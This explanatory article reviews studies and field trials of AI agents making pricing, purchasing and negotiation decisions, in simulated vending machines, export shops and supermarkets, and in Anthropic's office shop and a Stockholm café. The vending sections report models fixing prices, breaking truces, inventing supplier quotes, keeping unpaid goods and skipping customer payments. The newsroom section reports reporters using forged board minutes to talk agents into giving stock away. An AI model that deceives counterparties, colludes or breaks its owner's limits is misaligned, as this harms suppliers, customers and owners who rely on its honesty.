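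The player picks one of several baskets. Each holds between 0 and 10 of every prize, and the player must spend points, usually 2, to see how many of one prize a basket holds. If prize A is worth 20 points and prize B is worth 10, a basket with six As and four Bs earns 160 points, minus the points spent on looking. Picking at random earns 150 points on average, and the best strategy earns about 184.

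People chose the default basket 88% of the time when the game offered one. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini always chose it, and GPT-5 Mini did so 99% of the time. Models that always accepted the default scored well because the game set it to the basket with the most prizes. GPT-4o Mini earned only 143 points without a default, but nearly every model earned 175 to 179 with one, and people earned 175. An online shop might instead preselect whatever earns it the most, and an agent that always accepted would then cost its user money.

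Some of the game's suggestions were for a randomly chosen basket. People followed 35% of these suggestions when shown them before making their first choice. An earlier version of the study, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), found that eight older models followed such suggestions 62–99% of the time. In the 2026 study, most models earned less than people when the game included suggestions.

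Highlighting reduced the points needed to inspect one prize from 3 to 1. When another prize was worth more, people still inspected the highlighted one first in 57% of cases, while many models did so in 83–100%. This can be sensible when the highlighted prize is worth almost as much as the top one, since inspecting it takes a third of the points, but Cherep and colleagues count it as a mistake.

The strongest models did better. GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly from people in any of these main tests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed only on misleading highlights. Much of GPT-5's resistance came from its reasoning. At minimal effort, the lowest setting, it accepted 99% of defaults and 64% of early suggestions, and both rates fell as effort rose. In the default test, low effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal effort, and medium effort about 100 times as much. A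 firm that spends less on reasoning may therefore get an agent that is easier to steer.

The game is much simpler than a real shop. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), by the same group, tested agents on a realistic shopping site and found that they responded to nudges there too. Cherep told Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, that software might detect and remove malicious attacks, but that nudges will always exist. Sellers may also learn to design nudges for agents. Frey and Ethayarajh, in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, look for signs of this in more than six million Etsy product listings.

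### Taking the first offer

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which agents act for both buyers and sellers. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves a certain dish and has live music. It searches a directory, messages the restaurants' agents, receives offers and pays for one.

The customers' agents chose the first offer they received 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always did so in some conditions. GPT-4.1 was the least affected, but in one market it still chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third only 13%.

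These rates alone don't measure how much customers lost, because the first offer may be as good as the others. Suppose three restaurants meet every requirement and set their prices at random between $8 and $12. An agent that takes the first offer pays $10 on average, while one that waits for all three and takes the cheapest pays $9 on average. The restaurants also lose a reason to charge less, since answering first wins more customers than cutting the price.

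Accepting an offer that misses a requirement costs the customer far more. In the simulation, a meal was worth twice the average price if it met every requirement and nothing otherwise. If the average price is $10, a customer who pays that price gains $10 from a suitable meal and loses $10 on an unsuitable one.

This may help to explain why agents did worse when they had more options. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose offers arrived early. GPT-5's result probably understates what the model can do, because they ran it with minimal reasoning, the setting at which it was most easily nudged in the basket game.

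The order of the search results mattered much less than the order in which offers arrived. When three identical businesses appeared in one list, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. The agents may be able to compare options they see together but fail to wait for options that arrive one at a time. If so, a marketplace could reduce the problem by collecting offers and delivering them together. Agents also did well when the software gave them the three best matches, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

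### Haggling over a price

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain with one another over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The buyer's and seller's agents both knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent had a budget ranging from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

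Some agents broke the limits they were given. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in about 8% as a seller. GPT-3.5 did each about 6% of the time. More capable models did not always stay within budget more reliably. The reasoning model o3 exceeded its budget in 2.7% of cases, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o Mini. Ordinary software could prevent these errors by rejecting any deal outside the limits.

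Overpayment within the budget is harder to block. When the budget was above the retail price, several weaker models sometimes paid more than retail. The seller's agent would ask about the budget, the buyer's agent would reveal it despite an instruction to avoid doing so, and the seller's agent would quote a price close to it. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never overpaid in this way.

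Agents also won larger discounts when their budgets were smaller, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the smallest and largest budgets. Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents with plenty of money settle too early. But part of the gap arises because a buyer whose budget is well below the retail price can buy only at a large discount.

Zhu and colleagues estimated the cost of using a weaker agent by comparing 39 deals that every pairing had completed. When DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the average discount was 6.1%. Replacing the buyer with a weaker model raised the average payment by about 1–2%, and replacing the seller with one lowered it by 7–14%. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so these percentages mostly reflect house sales.

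The 7–14% that Zhu and colleagues describe as lost earnings for sellers in the second result is a drop in sale price, and profit can fall by much more. On a car with a retail price of $20,000 and a wholesale cost of $15,000, a seller who gives a 6.1% discount makes a profit of about $3,780. If a weak agent lets the price fall by another 14%, the profit drops by about 70%, to $1,150.

### Are these human errors?

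Models learn from human writing, so they may have picked up these habits from people, who also order too close to average demand and accept most defaults. A model that always accepts the default could still be imitating people if it picks their most common choice every time instead of matching how often they make each choice.

That explanation fails for early suggestions. The older models usually followed them, but a model that copied the most common choice would have ignored them, as most people did. Cherep and colleagues suspect that models too readily treat cues in their surroundings as instructions. Timing also matters. When the suggestion came after a first choice, o3 Mini followed it only 7% of the time, compared with 25% for people. In the T-shirt experiment, by contrast, late suggestions of a plausible price swayed Claude more, perhaps because the user was openly questioning its answer.

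A broader set of tests also gives little support to the idea that models' biases generally come from imitating people. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), models' average scores on 30 bias questions pointed in the opposite direction from human bias at every level of reasoning effort, except for anchoring. Reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models without reasoning. In the basket game, however, more reasoning usually made GPT-5 harder to nudge, so the benefit of reasoning seems to depend on the task.

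A simpler explanation for the newsvendor error is that the models often didn't do the calculation. GPT-4o's orders were almost perfect when the prompt included the formula, and asking Qwen to reflect more removed most of its error. The models may have learned from human writing to answer with a plausible middle figure, but in these cases getting them to work out the answer reduced the error.

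## Simulated businesses run over many months

The tests described so far keep most of the business fixed while the agent makes one kind of decision. In a simulated business, prices, stock, suppliers and cash affect one another for months. For example, a shop that orders too much stock one week may be unable to pay its suppliers the next, and may then cut its prices to raise cash.

These connections can change the best price. Suppose a shop paid $20 for a product, and shipping it abroad costs $10 in freight and tariffs. If the product won't sell at home and a clearance firm would pay only $17 for it, selling it abroad for $28 is the better choice, because that leaves $18 after freight and tariffs. A researcher who knows only the price and the costs would see a $2 loss and wrongly call the sale an error.

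Feedback also arrives late. Pan, Lian and colleagues (*Business Arena*, 2026) tested how misleading early results can be in a simulated export shop. At each checkpoint they made three copies of each of two shops run by Qwen 3.8 Max, let the copies continue separately, and kept the best two. The final worth was $108,878 when they selected every five days, but $93,111 when they selected every day, which was about the same as the best of six ordinary runs with the same total running time ($93,268). This is a single comparison, but it suggests one day's results are a poor guide to which decisions were good.

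These simulations involve so many connected decisions that nobody can calculate the best possible result. Researchers instead compare agents' results with those of a strategy written by experts or a program that can read hidden information, or with an estimate of what a skilled person would earn. A better strategy than any of these may exist, so agents could fall short of the best possible result by more than the measured gap.

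### A year with a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and has a year to make as much money as it can from a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email, moves deliveries from storage into the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and a run ends early if the agent misses this payment more than 10 days in a row.

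The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock does not count. Andon Labs, the company that built the test, averages five runs per model on its leaderboard. For the newest models in the table, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives averages of six runs.

| Model | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
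| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |
| Grok 4.5 | $3,900 |
| Grok 4.3 | under $100 |

A straight line fitted to the balances of the record-setting models rises by $822 a month. At that rate, the best balance more than doubled between late 2025 and September 2026, growing by about $8,000. Newer models did not always earn more, though. Opus 5.5 earned less than both Opus 5 and Opus 4.7.

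Agents could probably still do much better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, about four times what GPT-6 Astra made. That estimate is not a measured result from people playing the game.

The final balance is a poor measure of how well a model sets its selling prices. Andon Labs credits the top models with using their tools steadily throughout the year and with finding or negotiating good purchase prices. A model that pays $1.00 for a can of soda instead of $1.35 earns 35 cents more per can at any selling price, so it can rise in the ranking without setting better selling prices.

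Claude Fable 5.2 did poorly in November 2026 for reasons that also had little to do with its selling prices. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on Andon Labs' findings, the model ranked 12th although it is one of the strongest public models. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. It also suspected that it was in a test, and took a supplier's closure for a trap.

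### Cartels, broken truces and invented quotes

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench Arena, a version with several sellers. The agents operate machines at the same location and can email one another, but each is scored on its own balance. Some agents have used the emails to fix prices. According to the website Claude World, Opus 4.6 persuaded three rival models to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

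In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account, in which all three bought drinks for $1.50 and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14. Undercutting them was dishonest, but it was probably not a pricing mistake. It reduced Sol's margin only from 65 cents to 64, and if the three machines had been sharing customers equally and every customer then went to the cheapest, Sol's profit would have nearly tripled until its rivals reacted.

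Opus 5 broke 11 truces, while the GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one, according to Andon Labs' count in TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 also paid customers only $8.54 across six games and invented competing quotes to get lower prices from suppliers. It finished with the highest average balance, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

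An invented price quote can save an agent a lot of money. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 per soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price, 26% below the real one. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's price list, which it could do only because it knew the true prices.

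Andon Labs notes that models "misremember prices all the time", so it counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Memory errors can hurt the agent, which may set its selling price too low if it remembers paying $1.00 for a soda that cost $1.35.

Stronger models have earned more partly through this kind of conduct, but a model can score high without it. GPT-6 Astra has the highest solo balance and, according to Andon Labs, never lied. Collusion doesn't guarantee success either. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in five games, yet it finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

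In September 2026, GPT-6 Sol won three of four games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. None of them colluded, and Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. But all three lied to suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol also kept goods it had never paid for. Measuring how much the models earned through dishonesty would require runs of the same model with and without it.

### Fifteen models run an export shop

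*Business Arena*, by researchers at Alibaba and Yale, gives a much more detailed record of where the money goes. The agent starts with $80,000 and runs a shop that buys from suppliers and sells to businesses in several countries. It can choose from 965 supplier offers for 135 products, which Pan and colleagues based on real Alibaba.com listings. It competes with 60 scripted sellers, each following one of ten fixed strategies. A run lasts 30 simulated days, which represent a year of festivals and seasons.

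The shop pays $200 a day in overhead, plus a charge for the stock it holds. Tariffs, supplier prices and demand change during the run. Some sales require permits, which take time to obtain, and the shop is fined for selling without one. At the end, unsold stock is valued at 85% of its cost.

Pan and colleagues ran each of 15 models ten times in the same simulated market. In the table, order margin is the share of revenue left after product, shipping, tariff and insurance costs.

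| Model | Average final worth | Runs that kept at least $80,000 | Order margin | Stock sold | Average fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $188,488 | 9 | 52% | 66% | $2,900 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $168,867 | 10 | 39% | 94% | under $100 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $164,204 | 10 | 49% | 76% | $0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $125,952 | 10 | 47% | 70% | $100 |
| GPT-5.5 | $117,481 | 10 | 45% | 68% | $0 |
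| Kimi K3 | $112,278 | 8 | 47% | 77% | $1,800 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $93,946 | 4 | 33% | 72% | $6,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $93,066 | 6 | 35% | 95% | $6,200 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | $89,423 | 3 | 26% | 73% | $5,800 |
| GLM 5.2 | $55,742 | 1 | 17% | 73% | $18,400 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $52,533 | 1 | 28% | 48% | $22,400 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $47,956 | 0 | 18% | 55% | $25,000 |
| MiniMax M3 | $43,064 | 1 | 24% | 30% | $23,000 |
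| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $40,804 | 1 | 30% | 62% | $39,600 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | $20,856 | 0 | 12% | 39% | $51,800 |

Overall, 51% of the runs lost money. A better baseline than breaking even is a shop that never trades, which would pay $6,000 in overhead and end with about $74,000. Six of the 15 models ended with less than that on average. Repeated runs ranked the models in much the same order, though individual results varied widely.

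The best strategy that Pan and colleagues wrote by hand reached $436,195, a profit of about $356,000 and more than three times Gemini 3.1 Pro's profit of $108,000. The strategy is an ordinary program that uses only information the agents could see. It estimates how well each product will sell in each country and updates those estimates from market signals and its own sales. It first buys small amounts of many products, then spends the proceeds on the ones that sell. Near the end, it turns its stock back into cash.

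That program bought 52 different products, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol bought seven or eight. It also reinvested money from earlier sales in new stock more often. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the people who wrote the strategy also built the market and knew which evidence was worth checking. Four of their six expert strategies finished below Gemini 3.1 Pro's average.

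All six expert strategies had order margins between 58% and 73%, higher than any model's average, and sold less of their stock (46–61%). This suggests that even the better models charged too little, as the leading agents did in Bazaar when bidding for customers with hidden tastes. Cheaper suppliers or shipping routes would also raise the margin, so pricing may not explain the whole difference.

### Prices that left out part of the cost

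An exporter has to cover more than the supplier's price:

full cost = supplier's price + freight + tariff + permits + selling costs

Pan and colleagues call the full cost of obtaining a product, including freight and tariffs, its landed cost. If an agent leaves out any part of this cost, it sets its price floor, the lowest price it will accept, too low. In an invented example, an agent pays a supplier $20 for a product and sets the floor 25% higher, at $25, without counting freight or tariffs.

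| Country | Supplier's price | Freight and tariff | Full cost | Agent's price | Profit per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 | $3 | $23 | $25 | +$2 |
| B | $20 | $10 | $30 | $25 | −$5 |

Raising the price to $27 everywhere would cover the average full cost of $26.50, but the agent could still lose money if that price attracted mostly unprofitable orders. Rivals that cover their costs have to charge more than $30 in country B, so the agent would undercut them there. In country A, rivals could charge $24 and win the customers. If three-quarters of the agent's sales were in country B, it would lose an average of $1.25 per unit.

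MiniMax M2.5 made this mistake in one of its runs. It recognized that costs differed between routes, but wrote a pricing program that gave each product the same price in every country. As a result, 98 of 142 orders sold for less than their full cost. A few of these sales might have been sensible ways to clear old stock, but the program didn't set their prices for that reason. Because the error was in the program, it applied to every later sale without the model having to repeat its reasoning.

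The run was worse than usual even for this model, whose average order margin was 12%. But MiniMax M2.5 made a similar error when tariffs rose. It left shipping and tariffs out of its price floor and resumed sales on the affected route without checking the new tariff. The order that Pan and colleagues traced to this decision lost $34.15.

Gemini 3.5 Flash handled the same tariff change much better. It looked up the new tariff, included it in its prices for each country and paused sales to the United States. It later resumed those sales on terms that made the buyer responsible for the tariff. The order traced to that decision earned $2,136.48. The orders may have differed in size, so the difference in earnings doesn't measure what the mistake cost.

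MiniMax M2.5 used the wrong formula, but a model can also lose money by using the right formula with a wrong cost estimate. In a single run, Gemini 3.5 Flash calculated the full cost of one product for Brazil and earned a margin of 31.5%. It underestimated the delivery cost of another product and had a margin of −37%, so every $100 of sales cost $137.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model with the highest average worth, wrote a program that largely prevented such losses. The program calculated the full cost of each route and undercut a competitor only if doing so left a margin of at least 15%.

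### How much of the loss came from pricing

The weakest models lost most of their money to fines. MiniMax M2.5 ended with an average loss of $59,144, and its fines averaged about $51,800. If we add the fines back, the six models that did worse than an idle shop would have ended with between about $66,000 and $80,000. This correction is rough, because the permits would have cost money too, and a shop that has paid fines has less to spend on stock. Still, it suggests these models roughly broke even on trading.

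The first sale without a permit brings a fine of at least $500, the second at least $1,000, and so on up to at least $2,500 for the fifth and every later one. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro received an explicit warning and wrote that it needed to fix the missing permit, but never used the tool to apply for one. It made 34 illegal sales and paid $80,000 in fines, an amount equal to its starting capital.

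This was a failure to act on a rule that DeepSeek V4 Pro understood, not a pricing error. MiniMax M2.5 failed in a similar way when it identified that costs differed by country but wrote a program that ignored the difference. In long tasks, such failures may be a larger problem than weak economic reasoning.

Technical trouble with the tools probably explains little, since each model had only between 0.05% and 1.23% of its calls to the simulator fail. Using the tools too little was more of a problem. MiniMax M2.5 averaged 194 calls per run, or about six a day, while most of the stronger models made thousands. But making many calls was not enough on its own, since MiniMax M3 made 2,900 and still lost almost half its capital.

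Some models lost money through poor planning of stock and cash. Qwen 3.7 Max invested only 22% of its starting capital. MiniMax M3 invested more but sold just 30% of its stock. GPT-5.5 had no cash left on day 19 of one run, with about $90,000 tied up in stock. It stopped its own buying and selling program, cleared slow-selling products, raised prices that were too low, paused advertising and made buyers pay for freight and tariffs. These changes restored its cash and allowed the business to continue.

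Pricing still mattered a great deal when the rest of the business worked. When Pan and colleagues changed only the pricing rule in a scripted shop, full-cost pricing led to a final worth of $144,069, a very high fixed markup to $93,806, and pricing close to the purchase price to $35,697. Compared with full-cost pricing, underpricing reduced final worth by about twice as much as overpricing. The models near the top of the table paid few or no fines, so thin margins and the small number of products more likely explain why they fell so far behind the best expert strategy.

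### A supermarket and a software company

In *RetailBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found some of the same failures in a simulated supermarket. The agent starts with 30,000 in cash, pays 600 a day in rent and manages 96 products, each with five possible suppliers. It also has to handle spoiled goods, customer reviews, returned products and news that affects demand.

The test lasts 180 days, but only two of the seven models survived that long. Kimi K2.6 lasted 130 days and the other four lasted 58 to 73. Those four did little better than a shop with no sales, which could pay its rent for 50 days. Zhang and colleagues reported each model's best run instead of its average, so typical results were probably worse.

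| | Days survived | Final worth | Units sold | Sales returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference program | 180 | 131,510 | 267,998 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 180 | 24,351 | 136,405 | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 180 | 10,121 | 164,417 | 8.6% |

GPT-5.5 finished with less than it started with, and less than a fifth of the reference program's worth. Fixed rent makes this gap look larger. Rent came to 108,000 over the 180 days, so GPT-5.5 must have made about 102,000 before rent, roughly half of what the program made before rent. The program also had access to parts of the simulator that the models couldn't see.

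DeepSeek V4 Pro sold 21% more units than GPT-5.5 but ended with less than half of GPT-5.5's net worth. High sales volume did not indicate good management here or in the export shop, where Opus 4.6 sold 95% of its stock but made only a modest profit.

The supermarket's agents often chose cheap suppliers without giving enough weight to quality, which they could judge only indirectly from returns and reviews. This resembles leaving tariffs out of a price floor, because the agent counts the cost on the invoice and neglects a later one. But it is a purchasing error, and a higher selling price would not correct it.

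Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the agents looked up the important facts before ordering stock or changing a price. GPT-5.5 checked every required kind of evidence before 97% of these actions, while Grok 4.3 never checked every kind. But GPT-5.5's results show that collecting evidence was not enough. Zhang and colleagues found that the agents' clearest weakness was turning evidence into good decisions, and that they often did not go back to check the delayed effects of earlier decisions.

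*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a software subscription company. An agent running it could still fail to follow through on a plan, but could not make the exporters' most visible pricing error in the same form, because the company has no freight or tariffs to leave out of its prices. Pan and colleagues consider *CEO-Bench* a narrower test than theirs because it does not cover the full cycle of buying, shipping and selling physical goods.

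### What invented demand can prove

Even a simulator that models real customers inaccurately can prove that an agent makes certain mistakes. If MiniMax M2.5 leaves a known tariff out of its price floor, the floor is wrong however sensitive customers are to price. Paying fines for lacking a permit that the agent knows it needs is also a mistake regardless of customer behavior. These errors depend on rules and costs that the agent could look up.

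Whether a price is too high or too low depends much more on the invented demand. Suppose that a 1% price rise always reduces sales by ε percent, where ε is greater than 1. The most profitable margin is then

(price − cost) / price = 1 / ε

If ε is 2, the best margin is 50%, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 52% in the export shop. If ε is about 2.6, the best margin is 39%, which is what GPT-5.6 Sol earned. The best expert strategy's 73% margin would be right if ε were about 1.4. Demand in *Business Arena* is more complicated than this formula, but the best margin there also depends on how sensitive the designer makes customers to price. If they were more sensitive, Gemini's margins could be too high and GPT-5.6 Sol could be the better seller.

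Real data can narrow the designer's choices. *RetailBench* takes its products, starting prices and price sensitivity from the records of the grocery chain Dominick's. *Business Arena* takes tariffs from a World Bank database and seasonal patterns from official retail statistics. But the scripted competitors, the size of the fines and the compression of a year into 30 days are design choices. Every model in the main comparison faced the same simulated market, so the ranking might change in a different one. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their simulator to forecast the finances of real stores.

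The simulated people may also be easier to fool than real ones. The supplier that matched Opus 5.5's false $1.00 quote had no invoice to check, but a real wholesaler might ask for one. Agents could therefore make less money by lying to real suppliers than they do in the simulation.

Models can also learn how the simulator works. Fable 5.2 recalled from the paper on the vending test that each product had a price elasticity (the ε in the formula above), a reference price and a base level of sales. Knowing the form of the demand formula gives an agent an advantage it would not have in a real shop, but Fable 5.2 still didn't score highly, perhaps because its suspicion made it too cautious. Awareness of the simulation can also change how an agent treats customers. Andon Labs quotes Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway".

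High simulated balances also don't show that an agent can find real customers. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent businesses and try to sell to real people. Eight of the businesses listed in early December 2026 had made zero to four sales each, and all eight had lost money.

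## Real shops and live pricing tools

In 2025, Anthropic put one of its Claude models in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office to test it with real stock and customers. Andon Labs, which built the vending simulation, helped run the shop and has since opened a café and a store of its own. Published accounts of what the agents did rarely include enough sales and cost data to work out the best price, so pricing errors are clear only in extreme cases, such as sales below cost.

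### A month in Anthropic's office

The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. For about a month, an agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and also acted as the wholesaler, though Claudius wasn't told this.

The shop lost money. The table sorts the main mistakes described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the company's report from June 2025.

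| What Claudius did | Kind of fault |
|---|---|
| Quoted prices for metal cubes without any research, and sold some below cost | Price error |
| Charged $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that offered it free | Price error |
| Raised a price because of high demand only once (a citrus fruit, from $2.50 to $2.95) | Probably a price error |
| Did not take up an offer of $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online | Missed sale |
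| Gave out discount codes, and even a free tungsten cube, when customers asked | Gullibility |
| Announced the end of discount codes, then brought them back within days | Forgetting, or giving in again |
| Told customers to pay into an account that it had made up | Invented fact |

The shop's worth fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. This differs from the exporters' mistake of leaving tariffs out of a cost formula, because Claudius set its prices before looking up any costs.

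The Irn-Bru offer is the clearest missed profit, since the customer had already named a price. Claudius could have made up to $85, less delivery and labour, but it only promised to keep the request in mind. Few people will pay for a Coke Zero they can get free a few steps away, so it would probably have been better to stock something else.

Some of the discounts were also pricing errors. Claudius offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up nearly all of its customers, so the discount lowered the price for almost everyone. In the running example, where the best price is $6.30 and a unit costs $2.60, a shop that gave everyone 25% off would charge about $4.73 and lose $24.81 of its $136.90 profit. It could avoid the loss by raising the list price to $8.40, which comes to $6.30 after the discount. A customer pointed out the problem and Claudius agreed, but it soon went back to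 offering discounts.

Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too quick to grant requests, but the experiment didn't test this. The customers were also unusual, because they were Anthropic employees and many of them tried to make the model misbehave.

### Better tools and a manager

In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. It could now always see what it had paid for its stock, check prices on suppliers' websites, and collect payment before ordering an item. When a customer asked for a new product, its instructions were to research the price and delivery time before answering.

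Prices rose, promised delivery times became longer and more realistic, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the required checks among the most effective changes. That fits the first phase, when the worst losses came from quoting prices without knowing the cost. But the improvement can't be credited to any one change, because the models, tools and instructions all changed during the same months, the business added machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and customers had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

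Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. It set sales targets, ruled on financial requests and banned margins below 50%. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. A full refund gives up as much revenue as four 25% discounts on the same item, so counting only discounts would overstate the improvement. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have become profitable despite its chief executive, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

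Cash also made an arithmetic error. In one message, it reported revenue so far of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, but gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. The error was harmless, and a calculator would have prevented it.

Cash was both gullible and poor at pricing in a proposed onion deal. An employee asked to fix the price of onions for January, and Cash offered 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, the midpoint of a supplier's price range. If the market price rose above that, the shop would pay the employee the difference, and if it fell below, the employee would pay the shop. Even if $0.65 was a good forecast, the shop would only break even on average, so it would be taking on risk for no expected profit. A rise to $0.80 would have cost it $60. Cash dropped the plan when another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts in onions.

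### The newsroom that got everything free

In November 2025, Anthropic let reporters at The Wall Street Journal test both versions of the system on a machine in their newsroom. The first version, on Sonnet 3.7, was strict while only a few people could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. After more than 140 messages, one reporter persuaded Claudius to hold a free-for-all that was meant to last a day. Another told it that it was breaking a company rule, which he had made up, and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red. (The newspaper returned the PlayStation.)

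The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, at first refused to cut prices. The reporter who had arranged the free-for-all then produced a forged company document and fake board meeting minutes. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Cash's powers and all for-profit sales. Cash eventually accepted this, and everything was free again.

The agents set prices to zero because they accepted a false claim about what the owner wanted, not because they misjudged demand or cost. If the board really had suspended for-profit sales, giving the stock away could have been right. A better pricing formula would not have helped, but software that let only the real owner change the rules probably would have.

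Anthropic and Andon Labs told the newspaper that Claudius may have lost track of its goals because its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, had filled up. That is plausible, but having more customers leads to more attempts at trickery as well as more text, and the test can't separate their effects. Anthropic also said this model had fewer guardrails than the public version of Claude.

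The newsroom test was designed to find weaknesses, so it doesn't show how often ordinary customers would get free goods. FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025) assumes that Anthropic knew how the test would end. The company got publicity from it, although the coverage was unflattering.

### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened its café in April 2026. An agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, hired the staff and handled ordering and supplies, while human baristas made the coffee.

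The café took in more than $4,000 in its first 14 days, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. One customer paid Mona $952 for 300 coffees to give away, or about $3.17 each, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. But Mona also missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times, which led to expensive emergency orders.

Many of Mona's other orders were odd. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (AP, 2026) also reports orders for 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits. Mona ordered far too much bread on some days, and on others missed the bakeries' deadlines, so the baristas had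 to take sandwiches off the menu.

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told AP that the context window was the likely cause, because Mona "completely forgets" an order once it drops out of the window. This could explain why an agent would order gloves twice, and including a stock list in every prompt should prevent it. It doesn't explain the eggs, which Mona ordered in the first week, when few earlier orders could have dropped out. Either the agent had no information that the café lacked a stove, or it didn't take that into account. Nobody has published the café's daily orders and sales, so we can't tell whether buying too much bread was the newsvendor error of ordering too close to average demand.

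About four weeks after opening, the café had made $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, blames needless supplies for using up more than three-quarters of the budget. This probably overstates Mona's waste, because much of the money went on one-time setup costs that any new café would have had to pay, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's version of the AP story (2026).

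The café had still not made a profit by November 2026. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports fewer than 10 purchases on most days. On many days, the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the café's revenue, before counting coffee, rent and staff.

The café's sales have probably fallen a lot since it opened. Even without the two special deals, it took in nearly $200 a day in its first two weeks. Ten customers would each have to spend almost $20 to match that. Early visitors may have come mainly to see an AI at work, in which case the first sales figures were a poor guide to ordinary demand.

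Andon Labs has not run a similar café under a human manager, and such a café might also have lost money in its first months. There is almost no evidence about Mona's pricing because the reports don't give menu prices alongside costs and sales.

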